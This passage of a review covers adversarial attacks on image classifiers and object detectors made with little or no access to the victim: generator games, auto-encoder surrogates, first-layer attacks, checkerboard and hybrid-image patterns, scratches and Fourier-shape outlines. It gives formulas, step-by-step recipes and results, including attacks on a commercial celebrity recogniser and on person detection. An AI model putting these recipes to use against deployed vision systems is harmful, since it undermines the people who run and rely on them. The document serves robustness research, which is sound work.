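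SCOOTER did not include CDA, LTP or the other generators with a fixed pixel limit, but changes within a limit of 16/255 can still be visible. In the smaller study, people judged only 11.5% of the pictures from P2FA, an iterative attack run at that limit, to be originals, compared with 19.0% for LTA.

### What the attacker still needs

None of these attacks needs to query the victim model, except NAT when it makes several attempts. All of them need a pretrained surrogate network, and their success depends heavily on how closely it is related to the victim. A CDA generator trained on paintings changed 75.2% of DenseNet-121's labels when the surrogate was an ImageNet network. With ChexNet as the surrogate, the same method and paintings changed 29.0% at a budget of 10 and 44.5% at a budget of 16.

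Labels matter much less. dSVA uses none, even to train its surrogates, DINO and MAE, but these learned from the same ImageNet pictures as most of the victims. Needing such surrogates is hardly an obstacle for ordinary photographs, because anyone can download these networks. A specialised victim may have no related public network, and an attacker who has only images must then train a model on them, as in *Adversarial Example Games*.

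## 2020–2022: attackers who train their own models on the images they have

Two papers from 2020 studied attackers who train their own surrogate. Both use the name "no-box", but they allow very different amounts of data.

Bose and colleagues give the attacker a labelled reference dataset, a classifier to train, and knowledge of a class of models that contains the victim. This class can range from the victim alone to all DenseNet networks. Li and colleagues assume nothing about the victim's architecture, but their attacker has at most 20 labelled images and may not use a model pretrained on the victim's training set.

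*MF-CLIP* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the definition of a no-box attack again. It credits Li's team with the setting but lets the attacker fine-tune CLIP, which learned from 400 million image–text pairs. This may meet the literal terms of the 2020 rule, since CLIP was not trained on the victim's dataset, but the attacker no longer works from only a handful of images. *MF-CLIP* also classes any attacker who knows the distribution of the victim's training data as black-box, which excludes the attacker in *Adversarial Example Games* from the no-box setting.

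### A game between a generator and a classifier

The generators of 2017 to 2019 trained against a frozen classifier. In *Adversarial Example Games* (AEG), the classifier keeps learning too:

$$\max_{g}\,\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[L(f(x),\,y)\big].$$

The generator $g$ takes an image $x$, its label $y$ and a random input $z$, and returns an altered image within the budget. The first term is the classifier's loss on altered images, which the generator is trained to raise and the classifier $f$ is trained to lower. The second term keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary images from the reference set, because the real victim will be accurate on them too. In each round, the generator's weights are updated on a batch of images until it fools the classifier, up to a limit of 20 updates, and then the classifier is trained on the result.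 Because the classifier's weights keep changing, a method of altering images that works against only one set of weights soon stops working.

When $\lambda = 0$, the generator is trained to maximize $v$, the lowest loss that any classifier in the class can reach on the generator's images. The attack can be expected to succeed against an unseen victim because the victim belongs to the class, so its loss on those images is at least $v$.

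Bose and colleagues prove that the maximum and minimum can be swapped without changing the value of the game. This implies an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The loss is convex.
- The distance that defines the budget is convex.
- The generator can be any measurable function that respects the budget.
- The class of classifiers is convex, so that averaging the outputs of two members gives another member.

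The last assumption holds for the class of all measurable functions and for linear classifiers on fixed features. It fails for neural networks with a fixed architecture, since the average of two such networks is usually not a network of the same size. Bose and colleagues say that they do not prove the result for neural networks, and they have no guarantee that gradient training would find the equilibrium.

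Even where the theorem applies, the equilibrium attack is "effective against any classifier" only in the sense that it is the strongest attack against the best defender in the class. It may still be too weak to cause errors. Suppose each image is a single number, with all cats at +1 and all dogs at −1, and the budget is 0.3. The best possible attack moves the cats to 0.7 and the dogs to −0.7, and a classifier with its threshold at zero still classifies every image correctly.

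For linear classifiers and two classes labelled +1 and −1, the optimal generator has a simple form:

$$g^*(x,y) = x - y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*).$$

Here $w^*$ holds the weights of the linear classifier that best withstands the attack, and the formula requires all of them to be nonzero. The generator subtracts one fixed pattern from every image of one class and adds it to every image of the other. This is close to the toy attack that subtracts the average cat from the average dog, except that the signs come from a trained classifier.

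The best attack depends on the class of models it targets. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, the optimal attack on linear classifiers shifts each crescent as a whole, while the attack on polynomial classifiers pushes the crescents' corners together. An attacker who knows less about the victim has to target a wider class, which weakens the guarantee because adding classifiers can lower $v$ but never raise it.

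### What the game adds in practice

The test closest to the definition divided each dataset into random splits of 10,000 images. The attacker trained on one split and attacked classifiers of the same architecture trained on the others. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Adversarial Example Games (AEG) succeeded 87.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for an iterative attack that randomly transforms its inputs and runs on the attacker's own classifier. On MNIST both reached 89.5%. Most of the success therefore came from having similar data and knowing the architecture, and the game added at most three percentage points.

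AEG had a much larger lead when the victim's architecture differed from the attacker's, but this experiment stretches the definition because the attacker had the victim's training data and optimised against a pretrained classifier. Starting from a VGG-16 network, AEG caused error rates of 85.2% to 97.5% on five architectures, compared with 58.8% to 65.1% for the best iterative attack. Its results also depended on the starting network. Starting from a Wide ResNet, the first version caused only 40.8% error on VGG-16, well below three of the iterative attacks, while a revised version reached 86.2%.

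The robust CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group misclassified 21.6% of AEG's images, compared with 12.9% of clean ones. Bose and colleagues did not test AEG on ImageNet, and they describe scaling up to larger datasets as a major challenge. Within these limits, AEG shows that an attacker can train a generator with a labelled dataset and a guess at the architecture, without using anyone else's model.

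### Prototypical reconstruction

An ordinary classifier trained on only 20 images memorises them, and attacks prepared on it barely transfer. Li and colleagues instead trained an auto-encoder, which compresses an image and then redraws it. Predicting every pixel of an output gives the network much more to learn from each image than predicting one label does.

A plain auto-encoder isn't trained to tell classes apart, so the method called prototypical reconstruction changes the image it must output.

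1. The attacker collects 20 images from two classes, including the image to be attacked.
2. The attacker picks one image from each class at random as its prototype, $x^{(0)}$ and $x^{(1)}$.
3. The auto-encoder learns to output $x^{(0)}$ for every image of the first class and $x^{(1)}$ for every image of the second. The loss is the squared distance between its output and the right prototype.
4. The best version has 20 decoders on one encoder, each with its own pair of prototypes.

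If the classes are beagles and buses, the network must turn any beagle image into one particular beagle image, and likewise for buses. To do this, it must find features that separate the two classes.

The auto-encoder outputs a picture, so the attacker needs a way to turn that picture into a class probability. Writing $A(x)$ for the output, Li and colleagues use

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\|A(x)-x^{(y)}\|^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\|A(x)-x^{(j)}\|^2\right)}.$$

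If the output for an image of a beagle lies at squared distance 1 from the beagle prototype and 3 from the bus prototype, the probability of "beagle" is 88%. A perturbation that moves the output to an equal distance from both lowers that probability to 50%. The attack raises $-\log p(y\mid x)$ with 200 gradient-sign steps. A second stage of 100 steps, called the intermediate level attack (ILA), then pushes the encoder's features further in the direction the first stage found.

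They tested the attack on 5,000 ImageNet validation images and eight victim networks. The table gives the victims' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Training images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| Plain auto-encoder | 20, labels unused | 57.8% | 65.1% |
| Auto-encoder that undoes rotations | 20, labels unused | 45.4% | 53.4% |
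| Prototypical, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.3% | 43.1% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 36.3% | 39.2% |

With ε = 0.1, the auto-encoder attack, trained on 20 images, was stronger than the ResNet-50 attack, trained on 1.2 million, on seven of the eight victims. But with ε = 0.08 it was stronger on only two. Reducing the budget by a fifth weakened the auto-encoder attack by 12 points and the ResNet-50 attack by only 3. Both budgets are large, at about 25 and 20 of the 255 steps in a pixel's range, and Li and colleagues note that the larger one can leave visible artefacts like moiré patterns.

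The pretrained network, a ResNet-50, was also at a disadvantage because its attack used 300 plain gradient-sign steps, without the ILA stage that the auto-encoders got. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 network from a separately trained copy, and adding ILA lowered the target's accuracy from 22.4% to 10.0%. A fairer test would probably have put the pretrained surrogate ahead at both budgets.

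The comparison with the ordinary classifier, which had the same 20 images, is more convincing. It shows that the training task makes most of the difference when data are scarce. (An attack that draws repeated patterns and trains nothing later outscored prototypical reconstruction.)

### Faces and a commercial service

Li and colleagues also attacked face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They trained each surrogate on ten photographs of two people and measured similarity by the angle between feature vectors. Against FaceNet, one of the two open-source systems they attacked, the auto-encoder with several decoders produced more effective attacks than a pretrained face-recognition network did.

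They then attacked a celebrity recogniser run by the company Clarifai, which had labelled all of the unaltered photographs correctly. With ε = 0.1, the attack built from a few images reduced its accuracy to 15.40%. Attacks prepared on ArcFace, a face-recognition network trained on millions of images, reduced it to nearly the same level, 14.29%. With ε = 0.08, accuracy was 33.67% under the attack from a few images and 21.85% under the ArcFace attacks. As on ImageNet, the attack from a few images is competitive only when large changes are allowed.

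The Clarifai result is still the best evidence that this attacker is realistic. The service was a real product with private training data, and ten photographs of two celebrities are easy to find. Keeping the model and its data secret and limiting queries would not have stopped the attack.

### Adversarial pixel restoration

In *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022) got better results without labels than the best Li's team had got with them. They kept the auto-encoder and the limit of 20 images, but added a mild form of adversarial training.

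Let $T$ be a transformation that rotates the image or shuffles its tiles, and $F$ the auto-encoder, which has to restore the original. Each training round has two steps. The first takes one gradient-sign step to find a slightly altered image $x'$, within 2/255 of $x$, that the auto-encoder restores badly. The second updates the network's weights to lower

$$\|F(T(x'))-x\|^2 + \|F(T(x))-x\|^2 + \|F_n(T(x'))-F_n(T(x))\|^2,$$

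where $F_n$ is the encoder's output. The network thus learns to restore both versions and to give them similar features. To attack a victim, the program perturbs the image so that the restoration goes wrong. No part of this involves a class.

With ε = 0.1, the victims' average accuracy was as follows.

| Auto-encoder's task | Labels | Seven convolutional networks: Li's training | With restoration | Four transformers: Li's training | With restoration |
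|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshuffle tiles | no | 43.7% | 24.8% | 51.6% | 43.4% |
| Undo a rotation | no | 43.3% | 26.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% |
| Draw the prototype | yes | 29.3% | 22.8% | 41.2% | 36.9% |

The label-free versions beat the labelled auto-encoder of 2020 on convolutional networks but only matched it on transformers. On convolutional networks, adding labels improved them by only a few points.

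Malik and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting and a smoother loss surface, meaning that the loss changes more gradually as the network's weights change. Smoothing it further, by raising the training budget from 2/255 to 8/255, weakened the tile-shuffling attack because a surrogate that resists perturbations too well leaves the attacker little to exploit. The victims' accuracy rose from 24.8% to 35.9%.

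They also dropped the limit on data and trained one auto-encoder on 79,000 unlabelled paintings. With ε = 0.08, its perturbations lowered the average accuracy of the convolutional networks to 30.5%, compared with 35.9% for the best surrogates trained on 20 ImageNet images each. Unlike the 2019 generators trained on paintings, this attack used no pretrained network. It also used no ImageNet photographs or labels, which makes it one of the least demanding attacks that use learning.

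Using a single auto-encoder also avoids training a separate one for each group of images. Attacking 5,000 images in groups of 20 takes 250 auto-encoders, each trained for up to 15,000 iterations in Li's experiments. Suya and colleagues argue for comparing transfer attacks by running time instead of the number of attack steps. By that measure, the pretrained ResNet-50 would look far better, since anyone can download it and start at once.

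### Attacking only the first layer

In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, the attacker trains an ordinary classifier, a reduced ResNet-18, on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, about one per class. The classifier labels 96.4% of its training images correctly but only 2.4% of other images. The attack keeps only the classifier's first layer and alters an image until its features at that layer resemble those of a "guide" image from another class.

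This can work because image classifiers are most alike in their first layers. The paper builds on a 2020 study by Yuki Asano and colleagues, who found that the first layers of a network trained on very few images, with heavy cropping and other transformations, come close to those of a network trained on millions. Deeper layers need far more data. The full attack is much weaker without the transformations, leaving the victims with an average accuracy of 35.5% instead of 17.4%.

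The first-layer weights are still only an approximation of the victim's. Error TransFormer (ETF), the paper's main contribution, treats this mismatch as a disturbance of the input. Let $w$ be the surrogate's first-layer weights and suppose the victim's are $w + wA$ for some matrix $A$. Then

$$(w + wA)\,x = w\,(x + Ax),$$

so the victim's first layer responds to $x$ as the surrogate's would respond to a slightly different image. If the victim's weights are all 10% larger, for example, the effect is the same as making every pixel value 10% larger. The attacker does not know $A$, so ETF prepares for the worst case:

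$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{\|\Delta\|,\,\|\Delta'\|\le\tau}\; d\big(\varphi(x_g+\Delta),\,\varphi(x'+\Delta')\big).$$

Here $\varphi$ gives the shallow features, $d$ is a distance and $x_g$ is the guide image. The inner step searches for small disturbances that increase the distance between the two sets of features, and the outer step changes the attacked image to reduce that distance despite them. The derivation assumes that a suitable $A$ exists, which is an idealisation when the two networks have different architectures.

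The figures below are average accuracies for seven ImageNet victims, with PGD as the basic attack.

| What the attack uses | Training images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Whole network | 1,000 | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| First layer only | 1,000 | 26.7% | 47.6% |
| First layer with ETF | 1,000 | 17.4% | 42.6% |
| Whole network | 1.2 million | 14.3% | 23.7% |

The paper's main claim, that an attack using one image per class comes within about 3% of one using the full training set, is based on the third column. The gap grows to 19 points at the smaller perturbation limit of ε = 0.05. The claim also depends on the full-data surrogate using plain PGD. When that surrogate used the attack that randomly transforms its inputs, the victims' accuracy fell to 9.7%, almost 8 points below ETF's best average. On CIFAR-10, even at ε = 0.1, ETF left the victims with 22.4%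 accuracy, while the full-data attack left them with 3.1%.

The benefit of attacking the network's first layer instead of the whole network is better supported. With the same surrogate and images, this change halved the victims' accuracy at ε = 0.1. The attack also weakens slowly as the number of images falls, leaving the victims with 29.9% accuracy when the surrogate had 10 images and 39.4% when it had 2.

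The surrogate starts from random weights in these experiments, except in one variant. That variant loads a ResNet-50 already trained on STL-10, a ten-class dataset, and reaches 16.0%, slightly better than the surrogate trained from scratch. The paper presents this as a test with data from another distribution, but the images in STL-10 were taken from ImageNet, so the result is weak evidence that unrelated data would work as well.

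The paper also reports a large lead over prototypical reconstruction: ETF cut the victims' accuracy to 17.4%, against 29.3%. The 29.3% is an average of numbers almost identical to those Li and colleagues published for seven networks. Those networks had 87.1% accuracy before the attack, while the victims in the new tests started at 67.0%. ETF left 26% of the original accuracy and prototypical reconstruction left 34%, so ETF is probably better, but by less than it seems.

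The shallow attack, ETF, was more effective against adversarially trained networks than the attack using a surrogate trained on the full data. One such network, trained to withstand changes of 4/255, classified 55.6% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% under the full-data attack and to 29.1% under ETF. The attack budget was more than six times the one used in training, so this does not show that the defence fails against changes of the size it was trained to withstand. It does suggest that damage to basic features transfers to these networks better than perturbations fitted to an ordinary network's deeper layers.

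### Stopping the training early

A surrogate can evidently support a good attack even if it classifies only 2.4% of new images correctly. Miller and Vosoughi found a related effect with plenty of training data. They saved surrogates at regular points during 90 passes through the training set and prepared attacks on each. Attacks on CIFAR-10 worked best from surrogates about a third of the way through training, well before they reached their best accuracy.

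With ε = 0.05 and a momentum attack, a fully trained ResNet-18 surrogate lowered the accuracy of another ResNet-18 to 15.63%, while an undertrained one lowered it to 2.23%. On GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, accuracy fell to 26.64% and 5.62% respectively. The best point to stop training the surrogate was nearly the same for all victims under most attacks, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models, without querying the victim. Stopping early helped less on ImageNet, and hardly at all with a MobileNetV2 surrogate.

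Miller and Vosoughi give two reasons why partly trained networks make good surrogates. Their gradients point in directions more similar to those of other networks, and their loss surfaces are less curved, so an attack is less likely to get stuck on a peak that exists only in the surrogate. A regression on these two measures, with a constant for each surrogate architecture, explained 68% of the variation in the victims' accuracy. The lower curvature fits with the smoother loss surfaces in Malik's auto-encoders. Low accuracy alone does not make a network a good surrogate. The whole network trained on 1,000 images was a poor classifier and a poor surrogate because it had memorised its data, whereas an undertrained network has learned only the more general part of the task.

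Early stopping did not help when both the surrogate and the victim were robustly trained. The attacker in these experiments also had the same training datasets as the victims, which most no-box definitions forbid, so it is unclear whether early stopping would help an attacker with only a few images. Such an attacker would still have to train a model, unlike the kernel attacks, which compute a perturbation directly from labelled examples.

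## 2021–2025: repeated geometric patterns and simple shapes

A checkerboard is much simpler than Perlin or Gabor noise, which come from formulas with several parameters, but it can do similar damage. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) added a checkerboard to ImageNet photographs with a budget of 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, and the average accuracy of eight classifiers fell to 25.3%. The attack involved no training or optimisation. Prototypical reconstruction, the strongest of the 2020 auto-encoder attacks, had reduced average accuracy on the same eight architectures to 31.3%.

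### From artificial images to a checkerboard

The checkerboard came from a study of why universal perturbations send so many images to the same wrong label. One perturbation, optimised with VGG-16's weights, changed the network's label for 97.4% of images and made it label 90.1% of all images "brain coral". Random noise sent only 0.1% of images to that label, the share expected by chance among 1,000 classes. This result counts against a 2016 suggestion by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that such labels take up large regions of the space of possible images.

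Zhang and colleagues then fed the network the perturbation by itself. The class scores closely matched the average scores for photographs with the perturbation added. In the first few layers, the network's response to an altered photograph mostly resembled its response to the clean photograph. In the deeper layers, it mostly resembled the response to the perturbation alone, even though the perturbation was much fainter than the photograph.

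Two perturbations from separate runs each left the labels of about 1,300 of 50,000 photographs unchanged, and 1,028 of these photographs were the same in both runs. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 34. The photographs whose labels didn't change tended to have many edges or repeated patterns of their own.

If the photograph matters so little to the result, an attacker may not need real photographs to compute the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues computed it without labels, by lowering the cosine similarity between the network's scores for the clean and altered image. They first cut the training set to 64 photographs, which they rotated, cropped and flipped so heavily that the main object was often unrecognisable. The perturbation still changed 96.0% of VGG-16's labels. They then replaced the photographs with artificial "jigsaw" images, which are smooth within each piece and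 vary in piece size. The table gives averages over five networks with a budget of 10/255.

| Images used to compute the perturbation | Mean fooling rate |
|---|---|
| ImageNet training images | 94.2% |
| Jigsaw images, varying fineness | 84.1% |
| Jigsaw images, fixed fineness | 79.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 67.9% |
| Flat colours | 62.1% |

Using jigsaw images therefore lowered the attack's success rate by about 10 points, but the drop varied by network. On ResNet-152, the rate fell from 90.2% to 65.4%. The class impressions of 2018 gave about 74% on the same networks, and each impression had to be optimised separately.

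This attack still needs a network's weights, and it transfers only moderately. For example, a jigsaw-trained perturbation for VGG-16 changed 38.4% of ResNet-152's labels. To avoid needing a network, Zhang and colleagues tried patterns that anyone can draw. They also tested whether removing the photograph's fine detail first strengthened the attack, while keeping the total change within the budget of 0.1. The figures are the average accuracy of the eight classifiers, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

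| Pattern | Added directly | Added after removing fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 67.3% | 48.1% |
| Horizontal lines | 35.9% | 33.1% |
| Vertical lines | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| Checkerboard | 25.3% | 20.8% |

Removing fine detail makes a difference of 19 points for random noise but less than 5 for the regular patterns, so the patterns' strength comes mostly from their regularity. Results also vary widely around the average from network to network. The plain checkerboard left VGG-19 with 3.1% accuracy and SENet with 50.5%. Prototypical reconstruction was stronger than the plain checkerboard on three of the eight networks, but the checkerboard was stronger on all eight once fine detail was removed.

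### Hybrid image transformation

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* combines the same two elements more effectively. A hybrid image joins the coarse content of one picture to the fine detail of another, so people see different things from near and far. The attack, HIT, uses this technique because early layers respond strongly to fine detail. In one early layer of Inception v3, about three-quarters of the feature maps responded more to edges and textures than to plain areas.

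The attack has four steps.

1. Draw twelve concentric circles, shrink the drawing to a tile of 50 by 50 pixels and repeat it in a grid of six by six.
2. Blur the photograph $x$, which removes its fine detail.
3. Blur the drawn pattern $x^p$ in the same way and subtract the result from the pattern, which leaves only the pattern's fine detail.
4. Add the results of steps 2 and 3, and clip every pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original photograph.

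As a formula,

$$x^{adv} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x * G + \lambda\,(x^p - x^p * G)\big).$$

The star stands for convolution, which here replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights $G$ form a 17-by-17 grid and follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pattern and equals 1 in the main experiments.

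Here is the calculation for a single row of six pixels, with a budget of 16 and blur weights of ¼, ½, ¼ instead of the large Gaussian. The photograph has an edge in the middle, the pattern alternates between 130 and 110, and both continue the same way beyond the row.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Blurred photograph | 100 | 100 | 115 | 145 | 160 | 160 |
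| Drawn pattern | 130 | 110 | 130 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| Fine detail of the pattern | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Sum | 110 | 90 | 125 | 135 | 170 | 150 |
| After clipping | 110 | 90 | 116 | 144 | 170 | 150 |

The flat areas now have stripes, and the edge has shrunk from 60 steps to 28. At pixels 3 and 4, the blur and the pattern change the brightness in the same direction, so the total change reaches the limit of 16. If the pattern started with its dark pixel instead, the two changes would partly cancel there and the edge would shrink only to 50 steps. How much of the photograph's detail remains therefore depends on how the pattern lines up with it.

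### How large the improvement is

With a perturbation limit of 25.5/255, the same as in the checkerboard test, HIT succeeded on an average of 98.13% of images across ten ImageNet classifiers. Every network had correctly classified all 10,000 test images before the attack, so ordinary errors don't inflate the figure. According to the paper, the previous best no-box attack, prototypical reconstruction, reached 68.74%, which is 29.39 points lower.

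That comparison mixes two test sets. The older figure is 100% minus the accuracy that Li and colleagues published for eight of the ten networks. It includes as successes the roughly 12% of their 5,000 images that the networks misclassified even without an attack. On the same eight networks, HIT averages 97.8%, while prototypical reconstruction fooled the networks on roughly 64% of the images they had originally classified correctly. A fairer comparison would therefore widen the gap to about 33 points.

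HIT's lead over the best earlier drawn pattern, the 2021 checkerboard, is smaller. The paper does not compare the two, but at this budget the checkerboard reduced the same eight architectures to 20.8% accuracy, and HIT reduced them to about 2%. Allowing for ordinary errors, that is an improvement of about 20 points, which is still large for an attack that needs only a drawing program and a blur.

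The attack's success depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At 16/255, average success falls to 88.67%, with individual models ranging from 70.3% (SENet) to 98.3% (SqueezeNet). At 10/255, the attack fooled classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft on only 38.85% of images. In the same test, BIA, the generator that attacks a middle layer of its surrogate, reached 48.1% with a ResNet-152 surrogate and 35.5% with VGG-19.

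### Pattern, tile size and density

Most of the paper's ablations, which change one design choice at a time, use a budget of 16/255 and the ten ImageNet networks. The simplest compares random noise that raises or lowers scattered values by the full budget with random noise that does the same to whole rows of pixels. The row noise was more effective at every amount of noise tested, and the difference grew as the noise covered more of the image.

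Repetition helps too, as the results for different grids of circle tiles show.

| Grid of tiles | Added to the photograph | Added to the blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 58.9% | 64.8% |
| 2 × 2 | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| 3 × 3 | 81.8% | 85.2% |
| 4 × 4 | 83.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 × 6 | 84.7% | 88.7% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few repetitions. Blurring the photograph adds 3 to 6 points, much as in 2021. As the number of circles in each tile increased from one to twelve, success rose quickly at first, levelled off at about eight circles and was highest at twelve.

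Circles were usually more effective than concentric squares and diamonds, and they changed the networks' intermediate features the most. Fine detail from photographs, even richly textured ones, was far less effective than the circles. Success fell to between 26% and 39% when a robin, a terrier, a mushroom or a flower head replaced the drawn pattern, so added detail alone does not explain the attack.

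The wrong labels suggest that one reason circles work is that networks mistake them for a real texture. "Shower curtain" was the most common wrong label on five of the ten networks, and on ResNet-152 it made up 75.8% of all errors. Shower curtains in ImageNet often have repeated circles. On the other five networks, the most common wrong labels were spider web (twice), peacock, umbrella and bottle cap, all of which have round or radiating patterns. Most Gabor patterns spread errors over many classes. The texture explanation is doubtful for Gabor noise and fits circles much better.

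### Settings chosen on the victims

HIT sends the victim no queries during an attack. But the ablations used to justify circles, twelve rings and a six-by-six grid were run on the same ten networks as the final attacks. Labels from those networks therefore guided the design, and no separate set of ImageNet networks was left for testing it. All ten are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, so even an eleventh network of the same type would be a fairly easy test.

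For ordinary networks, this probably inflates the results only slightly. Success varies by little more than a point between the four-by-four and six-by-six grids, is nearly flat above eight circles, and hardly changes when $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 10. An attacker who made a rough guess at these settings would do almost as well. A bad guess would do much worse, though, since using a single large tile lowers success by 24 points.

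Research outside the HIT paper also supports using circles. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) notes that PD-UA, a data-free attack from 2019, had worked best with a circular texture. Nakka and Alahi later found that the channels most disturbed by their generators responded to circular textures. These findings also come from ImageNet networks, but other researchers chose those networks.

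The problem is more serious for hardened networks, where the best settings differ. Against three networks with ensemble adversarial training, the two-by-two grid worked best, and seven-by-seven diamonds succeeded only 6.6% of the time. Against three networks from a study of feature denoising, a single large tile worked best. The reported results come from the same networks used to choose the grids. With those grids, HIT succeeded 48% to 62% of the time on the first three networks, but only 14% to 21% on the other three, which is 5 to 6 points above their error on clean images. An attacker who didn't know which defence the victim used would not have known which grid to use.

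Later no-box research has relaxed this limit on data. *PGA*, a 2026 paper, again allows the attacker a small number of unlabelled images and proposes a generative attack for that setting.

### Scratches that follow the victim's scores

Not every simple shape covers the whole image. Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, drew a few thin coloured lines or curves on a picture and left the other pixels alone. Their curves are Bézier curves, which graphics programs use for smooth outlines. In the simpler version that Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scratches*, used, the curve is

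$$B(t) = (1-t)\,\big[(1-t)\,P_0 + t\,P_1\big] + t\,\big[(1-t)\,P_1 + t\,P_2\big], \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Each scratch starts at the point $P_0$, bends towards $P_1$ and ends at $P_2$. Two coordinates for each point and three colour values make nine numbers per scratch.

The 2019 attack finds these numbers by differential evolution. It starts with a population of random scratches. To make a new candidate, it takes the difference between two scratches, adds a multiple of it to a third, and mixes the result with an existing scratch. It then draws the candidate on the image, queries the victim for its confidence scores, and keeps the candidate if it does better than the scratch it would replace. The 2022 version uses a similar but stronger search method. Both attacks need scores from the victim for every image.

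The table shows results against ResNet-50 when any wrong label counts as a success.

| Attack | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two curves, ImageNet (2019) | 70% | 30,472 | |
| Three curves, ImageNet (2019) | 73% | 21,988 | |
| One curve of up to 50 pixels, ImageNet (2022) | 55.8% | 866 | 75 |
| Three curves, up to 399 pixels in all, ImageNet (2022) | 97.9% | 302 | 27 |
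| Three curves, traffic signs (2022) | 100% | 68 | 6 |

The 2019 paper also reports a 98.77% success rate in making a classifier assign ImageNet images to a chosen class. The scratches used for that figure could have pixel values outside the range an image can store, so nobody could save or print the result.

Jere and colleagues first fixed the position of each scratch and searched only for its colour. With valid pixel values, the search got stuck, and one version succeeded on only about 2% of images. The attack worked once the search could move the scratches.

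The low medians of 2022 suggest that a scratch does not always need careful guidance. Half of the successful attacks on traffic signs took six tries or fewer, too few for a search to improve much. If every try had the same chance of success, a median of 6 would mean about 11% per try, and a median of 27 about 2.5%. These estimates are rough, because some images are easier than others and the search improves as it goes, but they suggest that a blind scratch occasionally works and usually fails. In many cases, the attacker may use the victim's answers mainly to see which scratch has worked.

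A thin scratch is also fairly easy to remove. Giulivi and colleagues found that a 3-by-3-pixel median filter restored the correct label for 77.1% of successfully attacked images and lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.7 points. HIT's coarser detail survived JPEG compression and a 5-by-5 blur.

### An outline fitted by gradients

Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, kept the colour of a shape fixed and optimised only its outline. They describe the outline as a sum of rotations in the complex plane:

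$$F(t) = \sum_{k=-K}^{K} c_k\, e^{ikt}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 2\pi.$$

As $t$ runs from 0 to $2\pi$, the point $F(t)$ traces the outline once. The coefficient $c_0$ sets the centre, $c_1$ and $c_{-1}$ give an ellipse, and the others add bulges and dents. A larger $K$ allows finer detail.

The method turns the outline into pixels by computing how many times the curve winds around each pixel. For a simple closed curve, this count is 1 inside and 0 outside. The method approximates the count with a smooth sum, so gradients can flow from the network's output through the pixels to the coefficients. The attacker needs the network's weights to compute these gradients.

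An outline alone can be enough to make a classifier assign a chosen label. For seven ImageNet classifiers, including two transformers, Wang and colleagues optimised a plain shape on a black background for each of the 1,000 classes. With $K$ above 20, about 90% or more of the shapes received the intended label. Simpler outlines, with lower $K$, did much worse. For example, a shape for "ice bear" reached 1.1% confidence with $K = 5$ and 98.9% with $K = 25$.

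They then placed a solid white shape on a person in a photograph and adjusted its outline to lower the confidence of the object detector YOLOv3. The shape was scaled, for example, to 0.6 times the height and width of the person's bounding box. As a control, they tried a rectangle, ellipse, triangle and star of similar area, and the detector's confidence stayed between 93.2% and 94.9%. With the optimised outline, it fell to 15.9%, below the 50% threshold for a detection.

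Covering part of the person was therefore not enough, and the shape of the outline mattered. The control is weak, though, because Wang and colleagues tested optimised outlines on 140 images but give only a single confidence value for each plain shape, and don't report how much it varies between images. They also don't say what happens if an attacker tries a plain shape in many positions and sizes, as a scratch attack does.

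### Why a pattern can work without guidance

HIT and the checkerboard fool most classifiers without any guidance during the attack, whereas a single shape seems to need information from a model. This may be because a repeated pattern disturbs fine detail across the whole image, including whatever part the network relies on. A single shape leaves most of the image's features intact, so it must be in the right place or have the right form to succeed, and the attacker uses the victim's scores or gradients to find that place or form.

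The total amount of change does not explain the difference. Shifting every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 16 steps gives an L2 norm of about 6,200. Three scratches that cover 399 pixels can reach about 8,800. A white shape on a large figure can exceed both, yet plain white shapes hardly affected the detector.

The difference between classifying and detecting doesn't explain it completely either. The 2021 checkerboard also lowered the average precision of Faster R-CNN, an object detector, from 37.0% to 18.3%, without being fitted to it. Perlin noise had done similar damage to YOLOv3, the detector that the plain shapes did not fool. However, the sizes of the effects aren't comparable, because these scores cover many classes and images, while the plain-shape control measures confidence in one kind of object.

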